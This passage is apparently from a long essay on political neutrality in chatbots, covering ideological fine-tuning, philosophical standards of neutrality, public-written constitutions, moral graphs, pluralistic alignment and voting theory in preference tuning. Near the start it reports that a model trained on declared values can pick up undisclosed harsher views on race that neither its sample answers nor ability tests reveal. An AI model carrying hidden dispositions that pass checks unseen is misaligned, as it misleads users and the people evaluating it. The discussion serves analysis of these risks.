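An honest label on a declared-value model can therefore still mislead. A maker could truthfully advertise training in free-market economics and sell a model that also has harsher views on race. Publishing the example answers wouldn't warn users, because none of them concern race. Ordinary ability tests wouldn't reveal the change either, since the copies trained on economics solved school mathematics problems about as well as the original. A model can also contradict its label, as Gab's Arya did when it often gave only left-leaning arguments despite being labelled right-wing.

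A maker may get closer to the intended ideology by covering many subjects explicitly in the training data. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained small models towards five positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right. Their data included party manifestos, bills in Congress and statements by American politicians on 65 topics. Training made the models much better at expressing each position, and naming the position in the prompt added little. Covering so many subjects takes far more work than writing 200 answers about economics, and the maker has to decide what the ideology implies on each topic.

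Corrections meant to make a model neutral carry the same risk. On Pew survey questions, the original GPT-4.1's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this gap to 0.008, while training on balanced economics reduced it only to 0.034. A company that judged neutrality by the gap alone would choose the right-leaning copy, even though that copy was more likely than the balanced one to express hard-right views.

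## Whether the alternatives avoid choosing values

A company that corrects a model's political lean needs a standard for deciding when to stop, and calling the goal "neutral" doesn't provide one. Political philosophers have long argued about what it means for a state to be neutral between its citizens' beliefs. Their distinctions apply fairly well to chatbots and help explain why people who all want a neutral model can call each other's models biased.

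### What neutrality can mean

A state has neutrality of aim if it does nothing intended to favour one view of how to live over another. It has neutrality of effect if its actions do not help or harm any such view relative to its rivals. Neutrality of justification allows officials to choose a policy that suits some people better than others, but not to defend it by arguing that one way of life is superior.

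*Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on conflicting ideals in AI, describes the philosopher John Rawls's view that neutrality of effect is impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which beliefs spread. The political theorist Alan Patten proposed another standard, neutrality of treatment, under which the state must accommodate rival views equally.

Suppose a chatbot corrects false claims about vaccines. If its developers only want it to be accurate, it has neutrality of aim. It also has neutrality of justification, because supporters of any party can accept medical evidence as a reason. But if one party's supporters believe more of the false claims, the corrections will hurt that party more, and the chatbot will lack neutrality of effect. A company might achieve neutrality of effect by training a left-leaning model on conservative answers until it influenced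 voters equally in both directions, but it would have to strengthen one side deliberately to do so.

The American order against "woke AI" bans only intentional bias. Paired-prompt tests come closer to measuring how a model treats different political views, so a vendor could comply with the order and still fail such a test.

Hagendorff rejects neutrality as a goal, arguing that a neutral model would have to be indifferent to harm. This is a good objection to neutrality of effect, which would make developers worry about which party a true statement helps. It is weaker against neutrality of justification. A model can refuse to help someone harass a neighbour because the harassment would hurt the neighbour, a reason people in every party can accept. Such reasons are harder to find when people disagree about who counts as a victim, as they do over abortion.

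### Four neutral answers to one question

A company that has settled on equal treatment still has to decide what to treat equally. In a hypothetical case, 60% of the public support one party and 40% support the other. A bill to ban a pesticide is backed by 90% of the first party's supporters and 40% of the second's, which is 70% of the public. Most experts accept the bill's main factual premise, that the pesticide kills bees. A user asks a chatbot for 200 words on whether the ban is a good idea.

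| Standard of neutrality | Words for the ban | Words against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal space | 100 | 100 |
| Public opinion | 140 | 60 |
| Midpoint between the parties (65% support) | 130 | 70 |
| Expert judgement | No fixed number, but the answer states as fact that the pesticide kills bees | No fixed number, but the answer does not present the pesticide as harmless |

Equal space would give a view half the answer whether 30% of people held it or 3%, unless somebody set a minimum level of support. Following public opinion avoids this, but people in the minority would always hear less of their own case, and the model would need different answers for different countries. The midpoint between the parties gives them equal weight whatever their size. If the second party shrank to a tenth of the public, overall support for the ban would rise to 85%, but the midpoint would still be 65%.

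Experts can settle whether a pesticide kills bees, but not how much cost to farmers is worth accepting to save the bees. Opponents who think the pesticide is harmless will also call the experts' answer about bee deaths biased.

The most defensible approach is probably for the model to follow the experts on the bees and give both sides equal space on the trade-off. OpenAI and Anthropic aim for something like this. But someone first has to decide which claims are factual and which are about values. The claim that the ban would ruin small farms, for example, is a forecast that economists could test, although it sounds like part of the dispute about values.

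### Whether a model can be roughly neutral

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can be fully neutral, because a moderate position is still political and staying silent tends to help the stronger side. They add that the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, and that nobody can reliably observe a developer's intentions or predict all of a model's effects.

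That last point shows that neutrality is hard to verify, not that it is impossible. Tolerance is a value, but opposing parties can share it. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept such values.

They also follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and suggest eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. A developer can make a model treat all users alike, make it mirror each user's politics, or document the model's leanings. The last way is to have many models with different biases, so that users can choose between them or compare them.

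All eight approximations of neutrality have drawbacks. Refusing to answer is safe but doesn't help the user. Giving related information instead of an answer can mislead. For example, if a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model states only the current share, it may seem to endorse that share. Some of the eight also conflict, since a model can't treat all users alike while also mirroring each one.

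Fisher and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models that companies have since replaced, so the design of the test is now more interesting than the scores. They decided in advance what kind of answer each type of question deserved, and they call these decisions subjective. They wanted several viewpoints on political opinions, which GPT-4o gave 99.3% of the time. They wanted direct answers to questions drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights, so it counted against Claude that it gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of them. Treating human rights as settled is a value choice, even though many people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't debate whether slavery is acceptable.

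### Who chooses in each alternative

The alternatives to today's mainstream chatbots also require someone to decide what each model favours, which questions it treats as open, and whether it has done what its maker promised.

| Alternative | Who decides the content | Who decides which questions are contested | Who judges compliance | Who can object or leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideological | The maker, or in China the government | The same people | Mostly the same people | Users can switch models, but every public chatbot in China follows the same rules |
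| Religious | The builder, by choosing authorities and texts | The builder, who may leave some disputes to clergy | Often AI judges, using a rubric from the builder or outside researchers | Users can switch or ask their own clergy |
| Neutral under government rules | Company staff, within terms set by officials | Company staff and officials | The company and the agency that buys the model | Companies can comment on the rules or turn down the contract, but an employee using the chatbot has little choice |
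| Unfiltered | The user, within limits left by the maker's training | The user | Whoever runs the model, or nobody | Users can retrain or replace the model, but people harmed by its answers cannot |

The alternatives differ most in whether one party holds all these powers. With Grok, Musk can dislike an answer, have it changed and declare the new one truthful. Under government rules, officials write the terms, staff train the model and agencies buy it, so each group has some chance to resist the others. The builder of a religious assistant chooses its texts but usually didn't write them, and a believer can quote those texts to dispute the assistant's answers.

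### Whether moving the choice helps

Supporters of these alternatives can reply that nobody should expect value choices to disappear, since courts and schools make them too. On this view, moving the choice is worthwhile if people can then see it, challenge it or opt out of it.

Written principles make a choice of values easier to see, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues in favour of Anthropic's constitutional method. But visibility achieves little without the other two, as China's published but compulsory values show. Fisher and colleagues warn that a biased model can influence even people who know about its bias, so labelling the bias honestly gives only limited protection.

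Ideological models have values that are the easiest for users to escape, at least in countries with a choice of chatbots. They do less well at showing users which values were chosen, because labels such as "right-wing" are vague.

A religious assistant can do well on all three counts if it cites its sources and shows where authorities disagree, as Fanar-Sadiq does for inheritance. A believer can then check a ruling, dispute it using the tradition's own methods, or consult someone else. An assistant loses most of these advantages if it presents one school's view as the view of the whole faith.

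Critics disputed contract language in the American procurement rules and officials dropped most of it, which shows that a challenge can succeed. Such challenges would be harder if the tests were secret.

Unfiltered models make it easiest for users to avoid values they disagree with. Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it, and no company can later change that copy. But this doesn't protect other people harmed by the model's answers, and the values it learned in pretraining remain hard to see.

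Changing who chooses the model's values can therefore improve matters. The size of the improvement depends more on these practical details than on whether the model is conservative, Catholic or neutral. None of this shows that whoever ends up choosing has any right to do so.

### Fair ways of choosing

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that even if someone discovered the true morality, they couldn't prove it to everyone who reasonably disagreed, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on them. He thinks developers should instead look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, and he considers three ways to find them.

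One alternative is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. But the most widely accepted rights mostly forbid things and would give little guidance on a question such as whether to ban a pesticide. People may also agree that AI should be "fair" while meaning different things by it.

Another alternative is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who didn't know which party they would support would probably want a chatbot that served both well. This is a good argument for even-handedness, but it doesn't settle how much space an unpopular view should get. Because the choosers are imaginary, a real person has to work out what they would choose.

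The third option is to let people discuss and vote. Gabriel thinks this can give principles a legitimacy that a good argument alone can't, because people have actually endorsed them. It also raises the questions of who votes, what they vote on, and how to count the votes.

### Letting the public write the principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept the rest of the training the same.

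Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement:

score = share agreeing in the first group × share agreeing in the second group

If these groups were the two parties in the pesticide example, a principle with 90% support in one and 40% in the other would score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The cut-off was 0.723, so the principle would fail despite 70% support overall. The formula comes closer to giving each group a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority".

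About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a standard test, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

Training on the public's principles did not measurably change which political groups the model resembled most. The model trained on them matched every group two to three percentage points less well, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. This is some evidence against the idea that a company's written principles cause the lean, since the lean remained when they were replaced. Both models had learned from the same pretraining text and the same human judgements of helpfulness, either of which could have caused the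 lean. But the public's principles may also have included too little about politics to make a difference.

The researchers still made many decisions and were unusually open about them. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, and balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region but not by party. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, including one about prioritising marginalised communities and another about protecting free speech. They set the cut-off to produce 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. A lower cut-off would have admitted more divisive principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

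Another difficulty is that the formula selects statements that hardly anyone opposes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that the results are often vague, and give the example "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." That principle does not help a model answer a question about abortion. A principle specific enough to help would probably miss the cut-off, so the model's answer would depend on its earlier training.

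### The search for values that both parties endorse

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted agreement on the more specific question of what an AI should pay attention to when it replies to a difficult request. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and had each choose one of three such requests. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks a chatbot what she should do. The researchers then used GPT-4 to interview the participants about how an AI should approach the request they chose. Anyone who offered a slogan was asked about their own experiences and the concern behind the slogan. GPT-4 summarised each interview as a "values card".

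Participants next read stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. This "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. An algorithm designed for ranking web pages then used the arrows to pick out the highest-ranked values.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's early report on the OpenAI-funded project, describes many cases in which Republicans and Democrats voted for different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. Disagreement about direction led the researchers to drop only two of the 71 possible arrows that had enough votes.

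This is more agreement than most people would expect on such subjects, but it is about how to advise someone. The institute acknowledges that participants could all want a chatbot to help the girl think clearly or find a wise mentor and still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. A model trained on the graph might get better at advising people without becoming any more neutral on abortion law.

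The method also removes some of the disagreement by how it defines values. Klingefjord and colleagues treat "Abortion is murder" as an ideological slogan with a more personal value behind it. But for someone who believes that a fetus is a person, that claim may be the most important moral fact in the case, and a card about finding a mentor leaves it out.

GPT-4's stories are another weakness. The researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns more generally that models can produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree. Researchers could test for this influence by showing half the participants an equally good story in which the person moves the other way. If participants approved of that change too, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than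 their values.

Participants also judged only the process, because nobody had yet trained a model on the graph. The institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked.

### Keeping the disagreement

Another approach, pluralistic alignment, aims to preserve differences between people. A pluralistic model might set out the range of reasonable views, adopt whichever view the user asks for, or give each answer as often as a population does. Asked about the pesticide ban, a model of the last kind would argue for it in seven conversations out of ten. That would represent the public accurately, but three users in ten would hear only the case against, by chance. A developer still has to choose which kind of pluralism to use and whose opinions to match.

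Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, finds that current methods of teaching models to follow instructions make them worse at reflecting varied human judgements. His alternative, which trains models on more than 40 datasets, improved both abilities. He also grouped people by the values that seemed to explain their judgements, and these groups predicted their ratings far better than demographic groups did. A panel that matches the population by age and sex may therefore still miss important disagreements.

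For *CoVal*, a public OpenAI dataset, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to write and rate criteria for good answers to contested requests. One version of the data preserves disagreements by keeping criteria that conflict, while the other keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request.

Under the shorter version, an answer on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy should include evidence from trials, thorough arguments on both sides and a discussion of incentives to work, and should not suggest that poorer people are lazy. People on the left and right could each find one of their concerns in that list. But Hitzig and colleagues caution that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Neither version predicts individual choices very well, since people choosing between two answers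 picked the one with the higher score only a little over 60% of the time.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

All these methods have to combine different people's judgements, and the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem is sometimes taken to show that this can't be done fairly. The theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow wanted a rule to work for any set of individual rankings and always produce a consistent order. He also required that if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too, and that the group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C. He proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

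*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to human feedback and concludes that any voting rule meeting the conditions would give all the power to a single rater. This is correct, but it doesn't mean that every way of combining feedback is a dictatorship or that all are equally unfair. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains that relaxing the condition about C leaves many usable rules. The theorem also applies only to rankings. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) discusses ways around it, including personalising models and pooling opinions expressed as probabilities.

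In practice, reasonable voting rules can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with an example of 23 voters and three options, which could be three principles for a chatbot.

| Ranking, best to worst | Voters |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Each option wins under one of three voting rules. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

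Preference tuning involves the same kind of choice, though developers rarely describe it as voting. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that the formula for training a reward model acts as a voting rule, and that the usual formula, Bradley-Terry, corresponds to the Borda count. If raters compared every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry would favour C. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that Bradley-Terry fails some basic standards for voting rules, and proposes alternatives that satisfy more of them.

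The example also shows that the choice of options can change the result. With only A and B on the ballot, A wins by 12 votes to 11. With C added, the Borda count puts B ahead of A by 24 points to 20, although nobody has changed their preference between the two. A developer can therefore change which of two answers scores higher by deciding whether raters also see a third. If developers published the options and the individual votes, outsiders could recount the votes under other rules. A principle that won under all of them would have a much better claim to public support than one that won only under the developer's chosen rule.
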